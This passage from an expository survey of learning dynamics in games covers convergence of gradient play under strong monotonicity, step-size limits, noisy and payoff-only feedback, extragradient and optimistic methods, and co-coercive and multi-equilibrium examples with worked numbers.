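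The paper also applies the method to a zero-sum game that has no Nash equilibrium because one player forgets an earlier move. That player's payoff contains the term $10x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both its own probabilities. The bound at the second level is $-10$, so the game is far from certified. Another semidefinite program finds the nearest game that the hierarchy can certify, measuring distance by the largest change in any payoff coefficient. It removes the $x_1x_2$ term, which gives a distance of 10. It also lowers the other six coefficients by 10 each, which doesn't increase the distance, although deleting the one term would have been enough. The paper also measures how large $\varepsilon$ must be for the game to become certified when each agent has a penalty $\varepsilon\|x_i\|^2$. In this game $\varepsilon = 5$ would be enough, since it adds $2\varepsilon = 10$ to every own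 effect.

On a laptop, the two smaller test problems took 0.05 seconds or less, while a two-player game with payoffs of degree 8 and only two free probabilities per player took 37.5 seconds. Leon and colleagues quote the usual rule of thumb that problems of degree 4 or 6 can have at most about a dozen variables.

### One equilibrium without strong monotonicity

Strong monotonicity is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary. Parise and Ozdaglar show this with a model of a race between two players. Each chooses an effort between 1 and 5, and its best effort is $1 + \gamma z(5 - z)$, capped at 5, where $z$ is the rival's effort. A player's best effort rises with its rival's until the rival's effort reaches 2.5, then falls. The own effect is 1 and the rival's effect is at most $5\gamma$ in size, so strong monotonicity holds only for $\gamma < 0.2$. Yet the equilibrium is unique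 up to $\gamma \approx 0.487$. Beyond that there are two more equilibria, in each of which one player works hard and the other does little.

Learners can fail to find an equilibrium even when it is unique, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's game of two agents in a disc. That game is not monotone. Near the centre $F_i = 2(x_i - 2x_j)$, so if both agents move by the same $d \neq 0$, both entries of $F$ change by $-2d$. The inner product of the agents' moves and the change in $F$ is then $-4\|d\|^2$, but monotonicity requires it to be at least zero.

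## When learning converges under strong monotonicity, and how fast

In a strongly monotone game, by contrast, projected gradient play converges to the equilibrium $x^*$ if the agents take small enough steps. The proofs all show that the squared distance $V = \|x - x^*\|^2$ shrinks from round to round.

They rest on one inequality. Since $x^*$ is an equilibrium, $F(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0$ for every allowed $x$. Adding this to the definition of strong monotonicity gives

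$$F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge \mu\,\|x - x^*\|^2.$$

So wherever play is, the agents' combined slopes point back towards the equilibrium, and more strongly the farther away it is. A single agent may still move away from its equilibrium strategy for a while.

### Very small steps

Suppose first that the steps are so small that play is effectively continuous. Each action changes at the rate $-F_i(x)$, except that an agent at zero with $F_i > 0$ stays there. If no agent is stuck at zero, then

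$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \le -2\mu V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(t) \le e^{-2\mu t}\,V(0).$$

An agent stuck at zero can only help convergence, because staying put removes from the sum the term $-2F_i(x)(0 - x_i^*) = 2F_i(x)x_i^*$, which is zero or positive.

The distance itself therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. It shrinks by at least 63% per unit of time for the two identical firms, where $\mu = 1$, and by at least 39% in the data-collection game, where $\mu = 0.5$. How strongly the agents influence each other affects this bound only through $\mu$.

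Each agent needs to know only the slope of its payoff with respect to its own action, at the current actions. In a market with price $a - bX$, where $X$ is total output, firm $i$'s slope is the price minus $bx_i$ minus its marginal cost. The firm can compute this without seeing any rival's output, as long as it knows $b$.

Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn (2011), in *Learning equilibria in constrained Nash-Cournot games with misspecified demand functions*, study firms that don't know $b$ and can't observe total output. Each firm guesses $b$ and every rival's output, and corrects its guess of $b$ when the observed price differs from the one it predicted. The combined system of outputs and guesses is no longer monotone. Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn still prove convergence to the true equilibrium, but only by assuming that all firms start from the same guesses and know each other's costs and capacities,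 which are strong assumptions for competitors.

### Steps of a fixed size

With a step size $\eta$, play can overshoot. The equilibrium is a resting point, so $x^* = \max(0,\, x^* - \eta F(x^*))$, with the maximum taken agent by agent. Cutting two numbers off at zero never moves them further apart. After one round, the new squared distance is therefore at most

$$\|(x - x^*) - \eta(F(x) - F(x^*))\|^2 = V - 2\eta\,(F(x) - F(x^*))\cdot(x - x^*) + \eta^2\|F(x) - F(x^*)\|^2.$$

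Strong monotonicity bounds the middle term and the Lipschitz constant bounds the last one, so

$$V_{\text{new}} \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,V.$$

The factor is below 1 exactly when $\eta < 2\mu/L^2$. With any such step size, learning converges at least geometrically from any starting point. Jiang and colleagues give the same limit on the step size for firms choosing output.

The best step according to this bound is $\eta = \mu/L^2$, which makes the factor $1 - \mu^2/L^2$. Getting ten times closer to the equilibrium then takes about $4.6\,(L/\mu)^2$ rounds. In the data-collection game, $\mu = 0.5$ and $L = 1.625$, so learning converges for any step below 0.38.

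For the two identical firms, $\mu = 1$ and $L = 3$, so the general bound on the step is $2/9 \approx 0.22$. But their market is a potential game, where any step below $2/L$ works. The Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between $\mu$ and $L$, so a gradient step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most the larger of $|1 - \eta\mu|$ and $|1 - \eta L|$. Here that means any step below 0.67 works, and a step of 0.5 halves the distance every round. With ten identical firms, $L = 11$, and the limit is 0.18 for a potential game but 0.017 under the general bound.

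An agent that knows only its own payoffs can't calculate these limits, because both $\mu$ and $L$ depend on everyone's payoffs. A step that is too small only slows convergence, so too small a step is safer than too large a one.

### A game in which the limit is exact

The general limit may look overcautious, but some strongly monotone games need it. Take two agents with

$$F(x) = Mx - a, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ -k & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

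Agent 1 wants to lower its action when agent 2 raises its own, while agent 2 wants to raise its action when agent 1 does. For any change $d$, the two cross terms in $d \cdot Md$ cancel and leave $\|d\|^2$, so the strong monotonicity constant is $\mu = 1$ however large the influence $k$ is. The Lipschitz constant $L = \sqrt{1 + k^2}$ grows with $k$.

As long as neither action hits zero, one round of gradient play multiplies the squared distance by exactly

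$$(1 - \eta)^2 + \eta^2k^2 = 1 - 2\eta + \eta^2(1 + k^2),$$

which is the bound with equality. Play converges exactly when $\eta < 2/(1 + k^2)$.

Let $k = 3$ and $a = (4, -2)$, so that $F_1 = x_1 + 3x_2 - 4$ and $F_2 = x_2 - 3x_1 + 2$. The equilibrium is $(1, 1)$ and the step-size limit is 0.2. Suppose play starts at $(1.5, 1)$, where the squared distance to the equilibrium is 0.25.

| Step $\eta$ | Actions after one round | Squared distance | Long-run behaviour |
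|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.45, 1.15) | 0.225 | Spirals in |
| 0.2 | (1.40, 1.30) | 0.25 | Circles forever |
| 0.3 | (1.35, 1.45) | 0.325 | Spirals out |

Agent 2 starts at its equilibrium action and moves away from it in all three cases. With $\eta = 0.1$, agent 1 makes enough progress that the pair of actions still gets closer to equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.2$, each round rotates the pair by about 37 degrees around $(1, 1)$ without changing its distance from that point. With $\eta = 0.3$, play moves outward until some action reaches zero. Play can't settle there, because $(1, 1)$ is the only resting point.

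A potential game with the same $\mu$ and $L$ would allow steps up to 0.63. The rotating game needs smaller steps because each agent's move changes the direction in which the other should go, and a large step carries both agents past the point where they should change direction. Even with the best step, 0.1, the agents need about 44 rounds to get ten times closer to the equilibrium. With $k = 10$, the best step is about 0.01 and they need about 460 rounds, although $\mu$ hasn't changed.

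### Best response can fail in the same game

In the game with $k = 3$, agent 1's best response is $\max(0,\, 4 - 3x_2)$ and agent 2's is $\max(0,\, 3x_1 - 2)$. If both agents respond simultaneously, starting from $(4, 10)$, play cycles through $(0, 10)$, $(0, 0)$, $(4, 0)$, and back to $(4, 10)$.

Play ends up in this cycle from any starting point at which neither action is exactly 1. Near the equilibrium, each round of best responses triples the distance from it. Payoffs of $4x_1 - x_1^2/2 - 3x_1x_2$ for agent 1 and $3x_1x_2 - 2x_2 - x_2^2/2$ for agent 2 produce this $F$. With these payoffs, each agent earns 0.5 at the equilibrium, but over the cycle agent 1 averages $-26$ and agent 2 averages $-5$.

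Away from zero, a best response in this game equals a gradient step with $\eta = 1$, which is five times the limit. An agent that moves only a tenth of the way to its best response is therefore taking a gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$, which converges near the equilibrium.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games*, give a condition under which simultaneous best response does work. Let $\ell$ bound how fast $F_i$ changes with the other agents' actions, for every agent $i$. With $n$ agents, best response converges if

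$$\mu > \ell\,\sqrt{n - 1},$$

and each round multiplies the distance by at most $\ell\sqrt{n-1}/\mu$.

If the other agents are at distance $D$ from their equilibrium actions, $F_i$ shifts by at most $\ell D$. Since $F_i$ rises by at least $\mu$ per unit of the agent's own action, agent $i$ can offset the shift by moving at most $\ell D/\mu$ from $x_i^*$, which bounds its new error. Squaring these bounds and adding them up counts each agent's old squared error $n - 1$ times, so the bound on the total error includes a factor of $\sqrt{n-1}$.

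Wang, Shen and colleagues call the condition tight. In their simulations of three two-firm markets, best response converges in the one that meets the condition and fails to converge in the other two, one exactly at the threshold and one below it. The rotating game is consistent with this, since best response converges there exactly when $k$ is below 1. But the condition isn't necessary for convergence. The two identical firms have $\mu = \ell = 1$ and so don't meet it, yet the error halves every round.

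The argument above uses $\mu$ only to measure how $F_i$ responds to agent $i$'s own action, so we can replace $\mu$ with the smallest own effect $c$, which is often larger. With $c = 2$, the bound for two firms is a factor of $1/2$, which equals the actual rate. For three firms, $\ell = \sqrt2$ and the factor is 1, which is consistent with outputs alternating between 1.5 and 3 forever.

Best response also requires more knowledge than gradient play, because each agent must know its whole payoff function and see what every other agent did in the last round. Wang, Shen and colleagues think this is realistic in supply chains, where firms can learn each other's past actions from public revenue reports.

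### Agents that learn at different speeds

So far every agent has used the same step size $\eta$, but real agents have no reason to. With the same $\eta$, a firm that counts its profit in cents takes steps 100 times as large as one that counts in euros.

Let agent $i$ use its own step $\eta_i$. The ordinary distance to the equilibrium may now grow in some rounds, but a weighted version still shrinks:

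$$W = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i^*)^2}{\eta_i}.$$

Write $d = x - x^*$ and $\Delta = F(x) - F(x^*)$. After one round,

$$W_{\text{new}} \le \sum_i \frac{(d_i - \eta_i\Delta_i)^2}{\eta_i} = W - 2\,d\cdot\Delta + \sum_i \eta_i\Delta_i^2 \le W - (2\mu - \eta_{\max}L^2)\,\|d\|^2.$$

The weights cancel the steps in the middle term, which leaves exactly the inner product that strong monotonicity bounds. Since $\|d\|^2 \ge \eta_{\min}W$,

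$$W_{\text{new}} \le \big[1 - \eta_{\min}(2\mu - \eta_{\max}L^2)\big]\,W.$$

So play converges if every agent's step is below $2\mu/L^2$, even if the steps differ. Agents don't need to know each other's steps. The smallest step determines how fast play converges.

For example, let firm 1 use a step of 0.1 and firm 2 a step of 0.01. Firm 1 adjusts quickly to whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2's step limits how fast both approach equilibrium. Getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about 156 rounds, compared with 22 if both use 0.1.

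One agent can sometimes exceed the limit if another is slow enough. In the rotating game with $k = 3$ and steps of at most 1, play near the equilibrium converges exactly when

$$\frac{1}{\eta_1} + \frac{1}{\eta_2} > 10.$$

With equal steps, the limit is still 0.2. But agent 1 can use a step of 1, a full best response, as long as agent 2's step is below 1/9.

Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, analyse unequal learning rates without assuming that the whole game is strongly monotone. Let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of learning rates. They show that play converges geometrically to a stable equilibrium if it starts in a small enough region around that equilibrium and all eigenvalues of $I - \Gamma J$ have magnitude below 1 throughout the region. Applying this result requires knowing the region. In games with several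 equilibria, the rates can also affect which one the agents reach. Under strong monotonicity they affect only the path, but Chasnov and colleagues find that the path tends to favour the slower learner, which could give an agent's owner a reason to choose its rate strategically.

### Noisy slopes

Suppose each agent sees its slope plus a random error that averages zero, and the expected squared length of all the errors together is at most $\sigma^2$. If $\eta \le \mu/L^2$, the earlier bound becomes

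$$E[V_{\text{new}}] \le (1 - \eta\mu)\,E[V] + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

With a constant step, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls to about $\eta\sigma^2/\mu$ or lower, then stops improving. If each of the two identical firms measures its slope with an error of standard deviation 0.5, then $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, and a step of 0.1 leaves them within about 0.22 units of the equilibrium in root mean square.

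To get all the way there, the agents must shrink their steps. Let $\eta_t = 2/(\mu t)$, with the count of rounds starting at a $t_0$ large enough that the first step is at most $\mu/L^2$. Suppose that $E[V_t] \le C/t$ for some constant $C \ge 4\sigma^2/\mu^2$. Then

$$E[V_{t+1}] \le \Big(1 - \frac{2}{t}\Big)\frac{C}{t} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{\mu^2t^2} \le \frac{C}{t} - \frac{C}{t^2} \le \frac{C}{t+1},$$

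so the bound carries over from each round to the next. The squared distance falls like $1/t$, and getting ten times closer takes 100 times as many rounds.

This schedule depends on $\mu$, and overestimating $\mu$ can make convergence much slower. If the agents use an estimate ten times the true value, their step size is $\eta_t = 1/(5\mu t)$, and the distance to equilibrium can shrink as slowly as $t^{-0.2}$. At that rate, getting ten times closer takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

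*Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (Jordan, Lin and Zhou, 2023) removes the need to know $\mu$. Each agent chooses its own steps using only its own slopes, and the squared distance to equilibrium falls like $\log^3(T)/T$ over $T$ rounds. Earlier adaptive rules needed information from all the agents, and Jordan, Lin and Zhou remark that agents able to coordinate that well wouldn't need to learn. The drawback of the new rule is the logarithmic factor, which is about 2,600 at a million rounds. But the rule has nearly the lowest possible regret for an agent with a strongly convex cost, even if the other agents behave arbitrarily, so such an agent has a selfish reason to use it. The results also cover games in which slopes can jump, so that there is no Lipschitz constant.

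The rate depends on the noise. The proof above assumes that the errors have finite variance, which the term $\eta^2\sigma^2$ requires, and mean zero conditional on the past. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) drops each assumption in turn.

The first case is noise with occasional huge errors, as in financial markets, where the variance is infinite and only moments up to some order $p$ between 1 and 2 are finite. The expected distance then falls like $t^{-(p-1)/p}$. At $p = 1.5$ this is $t^{-1/3}$, so getting ten times closer takes 1,000 times as many rounds. In the second case, errors are correlated over long periods, and the correlation between errors $h$ rounds apart falls like $h^{-\delta}$ with $\delta$ below 1. The squared distance then falls like $t^{-\delta}$, because persistent errors are harder to average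 out. Both results apply to ordinary gradient play with steps proportional to $1/t$, but the constant in the step must be large enough relative to $\mu$. The analysis also assumes actions have no lower limit, so it doesn't cover agents whose actions end up at zero.

### When agents see only their payoffs

Agents that see only payoffs can use the coin-flip estimate of Bravo and colleagues. Its exploration size $\delta$ has to shrink over time, and the convergence rate depends on how fast it shrinks.

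Exploring puts each agent about $\delta$ away from the action it would otherwise take, which adds about $\delta^2$ to the squared distance. It also means that the agents estimate their slopes at slightly wrong points, which adds another term of order $\delta^2$. The mean square of the estimate grows like $1/\delta^2$, so with steps proportional to $1/t$ the noise contributes about $1/(t\delta^2)$. Up to constants, the total is

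$$\delta^2 + \frac{1}{t\,\delta^2},$$

which is smallest at $\delta = t^{-1/4}$, where it is $2t^{-1/2}$. The distance itself then falls like $t^{-1/4}$.

This rate took several years to prove. Bravo and colleagues proved $t^{-1/3}$ for the squared distance in 2018. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff later got $t^{-1/2}$ from the same learning rule by choosing the steps and exploration differently and analysing the rule more carefully, according to Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium* (2023). *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) reaches the same rate up to logarithms with another rule, and notes that it matches a lower bound Ohad Shamir proved in 2013. Since that bound holds even for a single agent with noisy payoffs, the rate is slow because of the feedback, not because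 there are other agents.

Dong, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, show that the $T^{-1/2}$ rate holds with high probability, not just on average, when each agent sees only its own cost at the action it took and knows nothing about the other agents' costs or options. Rates for merely monotone games are slower. With noisy slopes, *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) improves the best known rate that holds at every round from $t^{-1/5}$ to $t^{-1/4}$. For payoff-only play in zero-sum games, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* shows that the best possible rate in expectation is $t^{-1/3}$.

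A second payoff reading per round makes convergence much faster. In Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's version, the agents all explore at once, then all play their unperturbed actions, and each uses the difference between its two payoffs. Because that difference shrinks along with $\delta$, the noise stays bounded, and the squared distance to the equilibrium falls like $1/t$. However, all agents must return to their unperturbed actions at the same moment, or the difference will include the effects of other agents' moves.

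| What each agent sees | Squared distance after $t$ rounds | Rounds needed to get ten times closer | What the agents must also know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact slope | Shrinks by a constant factor per round | A fixed number more | A step below $2\mu/L^2$ |
| Its slope with noise | $1/t$ | 100 times as many | $\mu$, unless they use the rule of Jordan and colleagues |
| Its payoff, twice per round | $1/t$ | 100 times as many | $\mu$, and when to stop exploring together |
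| Its payoff, once per round | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 times as many | $\mu$, to set the steps |

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour need only the inequality at the start of this section, $F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge \mu\|x - x^*\|^2$, rather than strong monotonicity. The inequality compares each $x$ only with the equilibrium, not with every other list of actions. In their example, three agents choose numbers between $-1$ and 2, with costs $x_1x_2x_3 + x_i^2$. The game isn't monotone, since the Jacobian has a negative eigenvalue at $(2, 1, 2)$, but the inequality holds with a constant of 0.5 and play converges to $(0, 0, 0)$. But checking the inequality requires knowing the equilibrium.

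Agents in the same game may also get different feedback. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Learning in Convex Games*, let $m$ of $n$ agents see only payoffs while the rest see their slopes. Their bound on the squared distance is of order

$$m^{2/3}n^{2/3}\,T^{-1/3} + (n - m)\,T^{-1}.$$

If even one agent sees only payoffs, the first term dominates in the long run. That agent's exploration disturbs everyone else's slopes, so the better-informed agents can't settle either. With ten agents, cutting the number of payoff-only agents from ten to one makes the first term about 4.6 times smaller but leaves the power of $T$ unchanged. The authors simulated a ten-firm market for 3,000 rounds and found slower convergence with more payoff-only firms. When half the firms saw slopes, those firms ended up closer to their equilibrium outputs than the others did. The power $T^{-1/3}$ comes from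 the older analysis of payoff-only learning, and the authors expect it can be improved.

### Games and populations that change

If costs or demand keep shifting, the equilibrium moves and the agents have to chase it. Suppose each round of learning multiplies the distance to the current equilibrium by at most $q < 1$, and the equilibrium then moves by at most $v$. The distance $D$ satisfies $D_{\text{new}} \le qD + v$, so in the long run the agents stay within

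$$\frac{v}{1 - q}$$

of the moving equilibrium. If the two firms' equilibrium drifts by 0.01 units a round, a step of 0.1 has $q = 0.9$ and keeps them within 0.1 units. A step of 0.5 has $q = 0.5$ and keeps them within 0.02. Larger steps follow the equilibrium more closely but also pick up more noise, so agents facing both problems have to compromise.

Wang, Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for best response. If their condition holds in every round, the total squared error over time is at most a constant plus a multiple of the equilibrium's total squared movement. Each agent must know its current payoff function and the others' last actions.

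For agents that see only payoffs, Dong and colleagues measure the average of $F(x)\cdot(x - x^*)$, which is at least $\mu$ times the average squared distance to equilibrium. If the equilibrium's total movement over $T$ rounds grows like $T^\varphi$, their bound on this average works out to $T^{-2(1-\varphi)/3}$. They compare it with the $T^{-(1-\varphi)/5}$ bound from earlier work by Duvocelle and colleagues. At $\varphi = 1$, where the equilibrium moves at a steady pace, neither bound shrinks as $T$ grows. The faster rate assumes that agents observe their payoffs exactly, so it doesn't contradict Shamir's lower bound, which concerns noisy observations.

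The set of agents can also change between rounds. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (Al Taha, Rokade and Parise, 2024) studies games in which agent $i$ takes part in each round with probability $p_i$, and who influences whom is also random. Agents that are present take a projected gradient step, and absent agents keep their old actions. The equilibrium varies from round to round, but the paper proves that play converges to the equilibrium of the expected game, in which each agent maximises its average payoff over all possible rounds. With steps proportional to $1/k$ in round $k$, the expected distance to this equilibrium falls like $k^{-1/2}$.

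The proof treats random attendance as noise plus unequal learning rates. An agent that attends half the time learns at half speed on average, so the proof weights each agent's squared error by $1/p_i$, just as the weighted distance $W$ uses $1/\eta_i$. Agents need to know only their own action and the combined influence of the neighbours who attended. To get the $k^{-1/2}$ rate, however, the step sizes must depend on both $\mu$ and the lowest attendance probability.

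Suppose each of the two identical firms is in the market on a random half of all days. When firm 1 is present, its expected slope is $9 - 2x_1 - x_2/2$, so in the expected game both firms make 3.6 units. But a firm that is alone in the market would do best to make 4.5, and when both are present, each firm's best response to the other's 3.6 is 2.7. The output they learn is therefore right on average but not on any particular day. Al Taha and colleagues show that with many agents whose influence on each other averages out, the learned actions are, with high probability, close to an equilibrium of each day's game, and get closer as the population grows.

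## What happens when strong monotonicity fails

Every convergence rate for strongly monotone games depends on $\mu$ being above zero. If $\mu$ is zero, agents may circle a single equilibrium without reaching it. If the game isn't even monotone, there may be several equilibria, and learning may move away from some of them.

### A game that only goes round

Suppose agent 1 hides $x_1$ units of income and agent 2 spends $x_2$ units of effort on inspections. Hiding a unit gains agent 1 one unit of money but costs it $x_2$ in fines. A unit of effort costs agent 2 one unit of money and recovers $x_1$. The payoffs are $u_1 = x_1(1 - x_2)$ and $u_2 = x_2(x_1 - 1)$, so

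$$F(x) = Mx - a, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only equilibrium is $(1, 1)$. For any change $d$, the two terms of $d \cdot Md$ cancel, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone. It is the earlier rotating game without the agents' own diminishing returns.

With very small steps, the squared distance to equilibrium stays constant, because its rate of change, $-2F(x)\cdot(x - x^*)$, is zero. Play therefore circles $(1, 1)$ forever, taking about 6.3 units of time per lap. If it starts more than 1 unit away, an agent's action reaches zero and stays there for a while, and play ends up on the circle of radius 1, which touches both axes. The average action over each lap is exactly $(1, 1)$, so the time average converges although the actions don't.

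With steps of fixed size, play spirals away from the equilibrium. Each round multiplies the squared distance from it by $1 + \eta^2$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance doubles in about 140 rounds. Shrinking the steps doesn't make play converge. With $\eta_t = 1/t$, the distance never doubles, but it doesn't fall, and play keeps circling because the steps sum to infinity.

The same pattern appears in harmonic games, which Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues study in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026). In these games each agent has finitely many options, and at every combination of choices the gains and losses from all possible switches cancel out, after suitable weighting. The class includes two-player zero-sum games in which both players mix over all their options at equilibrium, but harmonic games may also have more players, several equilibria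 and an $F$ that isn't monotone. A broad family of learning rules keeps a weighted measure of distance to equilibrium constant in continuous time, but the ordinary discrete-time versions of these rules move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, at least when $F$ is linear.

### Looking one step ahead

Agents overshoot because each one reacts to the other's previous action. Ideally, everyone would use the slopes at the point they are about to reach, so that $x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta F(x_{\text{new}})$. No agent can do this, since it would need to know everyone's next action, but two learning rules approximate this update.

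In the **extragradient** method, the agents take a trial step to $y = x - \eta F(x)$, observe their slopes there, and then move from the original point: $x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta F(y)$. In **optimistic** gradient play, each agent guesses that its slope will change as much as it did last time:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 2\eta F(x) + \eta F(x_{\text{previous}}).$$

If a step would take an action below zero, the action stops at zero, as usual. In the inspection game, we can calculate the exact effect of each rule as long as neither agent's action reaches zero.

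| Rule | Squared distance is multiplied each round by | At $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient play | $1 + \eta^2$ | 1.0100 |
| Ideal rule | $1/(1 + \eta^2)$ | 0.9901 |
| Extragradient | $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ | 0.9901 |
| Optimistic (in the long run) | $\tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2}\big)$ | 0.9899 |

Extragradient converges for any step below 1. It converges fastest at a step of about 0.71, which brings play ten times closer to equilibrium every 16 rounds. Optimistic play converges for steps below about 0.58, though the formula in the table covers only steps up to 0.5.

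*A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) extends the convergence of optimistic play to rules that use more than one past slope, in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is linear in its own action. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove geometric convergence for optimistic and extragradient rules in harmonic games, under a mild condition that always holds when $F$ is linear. Play converges from any start in which every option has positive probability, and the start determines which equilibrium it reaches. The proof requires very small steps, and the rate depends on the game. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the last iterate of optimistic play can't be guaranteed to converge even at the rate $1/T$ without a constant specific to the game.

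Extragradient requires all the agents to take the trial step at the same time, because an agent can observe its slope at $y$ only when everyone is at $y$. In optimistic play, each agent only has to remember its previous slope, but that slope is a poor forecast if the payoffs have changed. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) shows that when a zero-sum game changes periodically, extragradient can still converge to equilibrium while optimistic play diverges. If the game settles down quickly enough, both converge.

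### A small penalty

The other repair changes the game. Suppose each agent in the inspection game also pays a penalty of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x_i^2$. This adds $\varepsilon x_i$ to $F_i$, so the game becomes strongly monotone with $\mu = \varepsilon$. The new equilibrium solves $x_2 - 1 + \varepsilon x_1 = 0$ and $1 - x_1 + \varepsilon x_2 = 0$, which gives

$$x_1 = \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

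Its distance from $(1, 1)$ is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agents end up at about $(1.09, 0.89)$, 0.14 away from the true equilibrium.

A smaller penalty reduces this error but slows learning. With the best step size, getting ten times closer to the new equilibrium takes about 460 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 46,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

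The new equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. No agent can gain by changing its action there with the penalty included, so without the penalty it can gain at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(z^2 - x_i^2)$ by moving from $x_i$ to $z$. If actions can't exceed 2, the gain is at most $2\varepsilon$.

When a game has many equilibria, adding a penalty also singles one out. With the penalty, the two neighbours who could split their good in any way each provide $1/(2 + \varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, these amounts approach the even split, which is the equilibrium closest to zero.

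*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) uses a penalty this way for agents who share a common benefit but may misjudge their individual rewards, for example by weighing losses more heavily than gains. The penalty gives the potential function a single maximum, and the agents learn the corresponding equilibrium. This is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error that depends on the size of the penalty. The method also needs a coordinator to pass on aggregate information.

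Fiegel and colleagues use a penalty for zero-sum players who see only their payoffs. Their method reaches the $T^{-1/4}$ limit for actual play, but the players must either know the number of rounds in advance to choose the penalty or restart with a new penalty as play goes on.

### Co-coercive games

Some games that aren't strongly monotone need no repair. A game is **co-coercive** if there is a constant $\lambda > 0$ such that

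$$\big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \ge \lambda\,\|F(x) - F(y)\|^2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Strong monotonicity compares the left side with how far the actions moved, while co-coercivity compares it with how much the incentives changed. A strongly monotone game with Lipschitz constant $L$ is co-coercive with $\lambda = \mu/L^2$. The inspection game isn't co-coercive, because the left side is always zero even when the incentives change. The game of two neighbours is co-coercive with $\lambda = \tfrac12$, although it has infinitely many equilibria.

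Ordinary gradient play works in co-coercive games. Let $x^*$ be any equilibrium and let $\Delta = F(x) - F(x^*)$. The argument used for strongly monotone games now gives

$$\|x_{\text{new}} - x^*\|^2 \le \|x - x^*\|^2 - \eta(2\lambda - \eta)\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

When $\eta < 2\lambda$, the distance to every equilibrium never grows, and it shrinks as long as the incentives differ from those at equilibrium. Suppose the two neighbours start at $(0.9, 0.5)$ with a step of 0.25. They move to $(0.8, 0.4)$ and then to $(0.75, 0.35)$, halving their distance to the equilibrium $(0.7, 0.3)$ each round. The gap of 0.4 between them never changes, so which equilibrium they approach depends on where they start.

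Random errors in the slopes make the analysis harder, because nothing pulls the actions back along the line of equilibria. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) proved the first convergence rate for the actions themselves when the errors don't vanish near equilibrium. The expected squared length of $F$ falls at least as fast as $\log(t)/t^{1/3}$, and the actions converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1.

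Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh (2026), in *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation*, improved this to nearly $t^{-1/2}$ and showed that this rate is essentially the best possible. Making $F$ ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds at $t^{-1/2}$, compared with a million times as many at $t^{-1/3}$.

The right step sizes depend on the noise. If the noise has bounded variance, steps proportional to $t^{-1/2}$ give the best rate. If the variance can grow with the square of the actions, the steps must shrink faster, so that their squares have a finite sum. Otherwise $F$ can grow without limit, because larger actions bring larger errors, which can make the actions larger still. Strongly monotone games don't need this restriction. Both papers assume that actions can be any real numbers, so neither covers agents whose actions can't be negative.

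### A game with three equilibria

In the next example, two agents discourage each other more strongly than their own diminishing returns restrain them:

$$F(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix}x - \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If one agent raises its action by one unit and the other lowers its own by one unit, the inner product in the monotonicity condition is $2 - 2k$. The game is strongly monotone for $0 \le k < 1$. At $k = 1$ it is co-coercive and becomes the game of the two neighbours. For $k > 1$ it isn't monotone. At $k = 2$ it has three equilibria, which can be found by checking the four possible active sets.

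| Active agents | Actions | $F$ | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | No |
| Agent 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Agent 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Both | (1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) | Yes |

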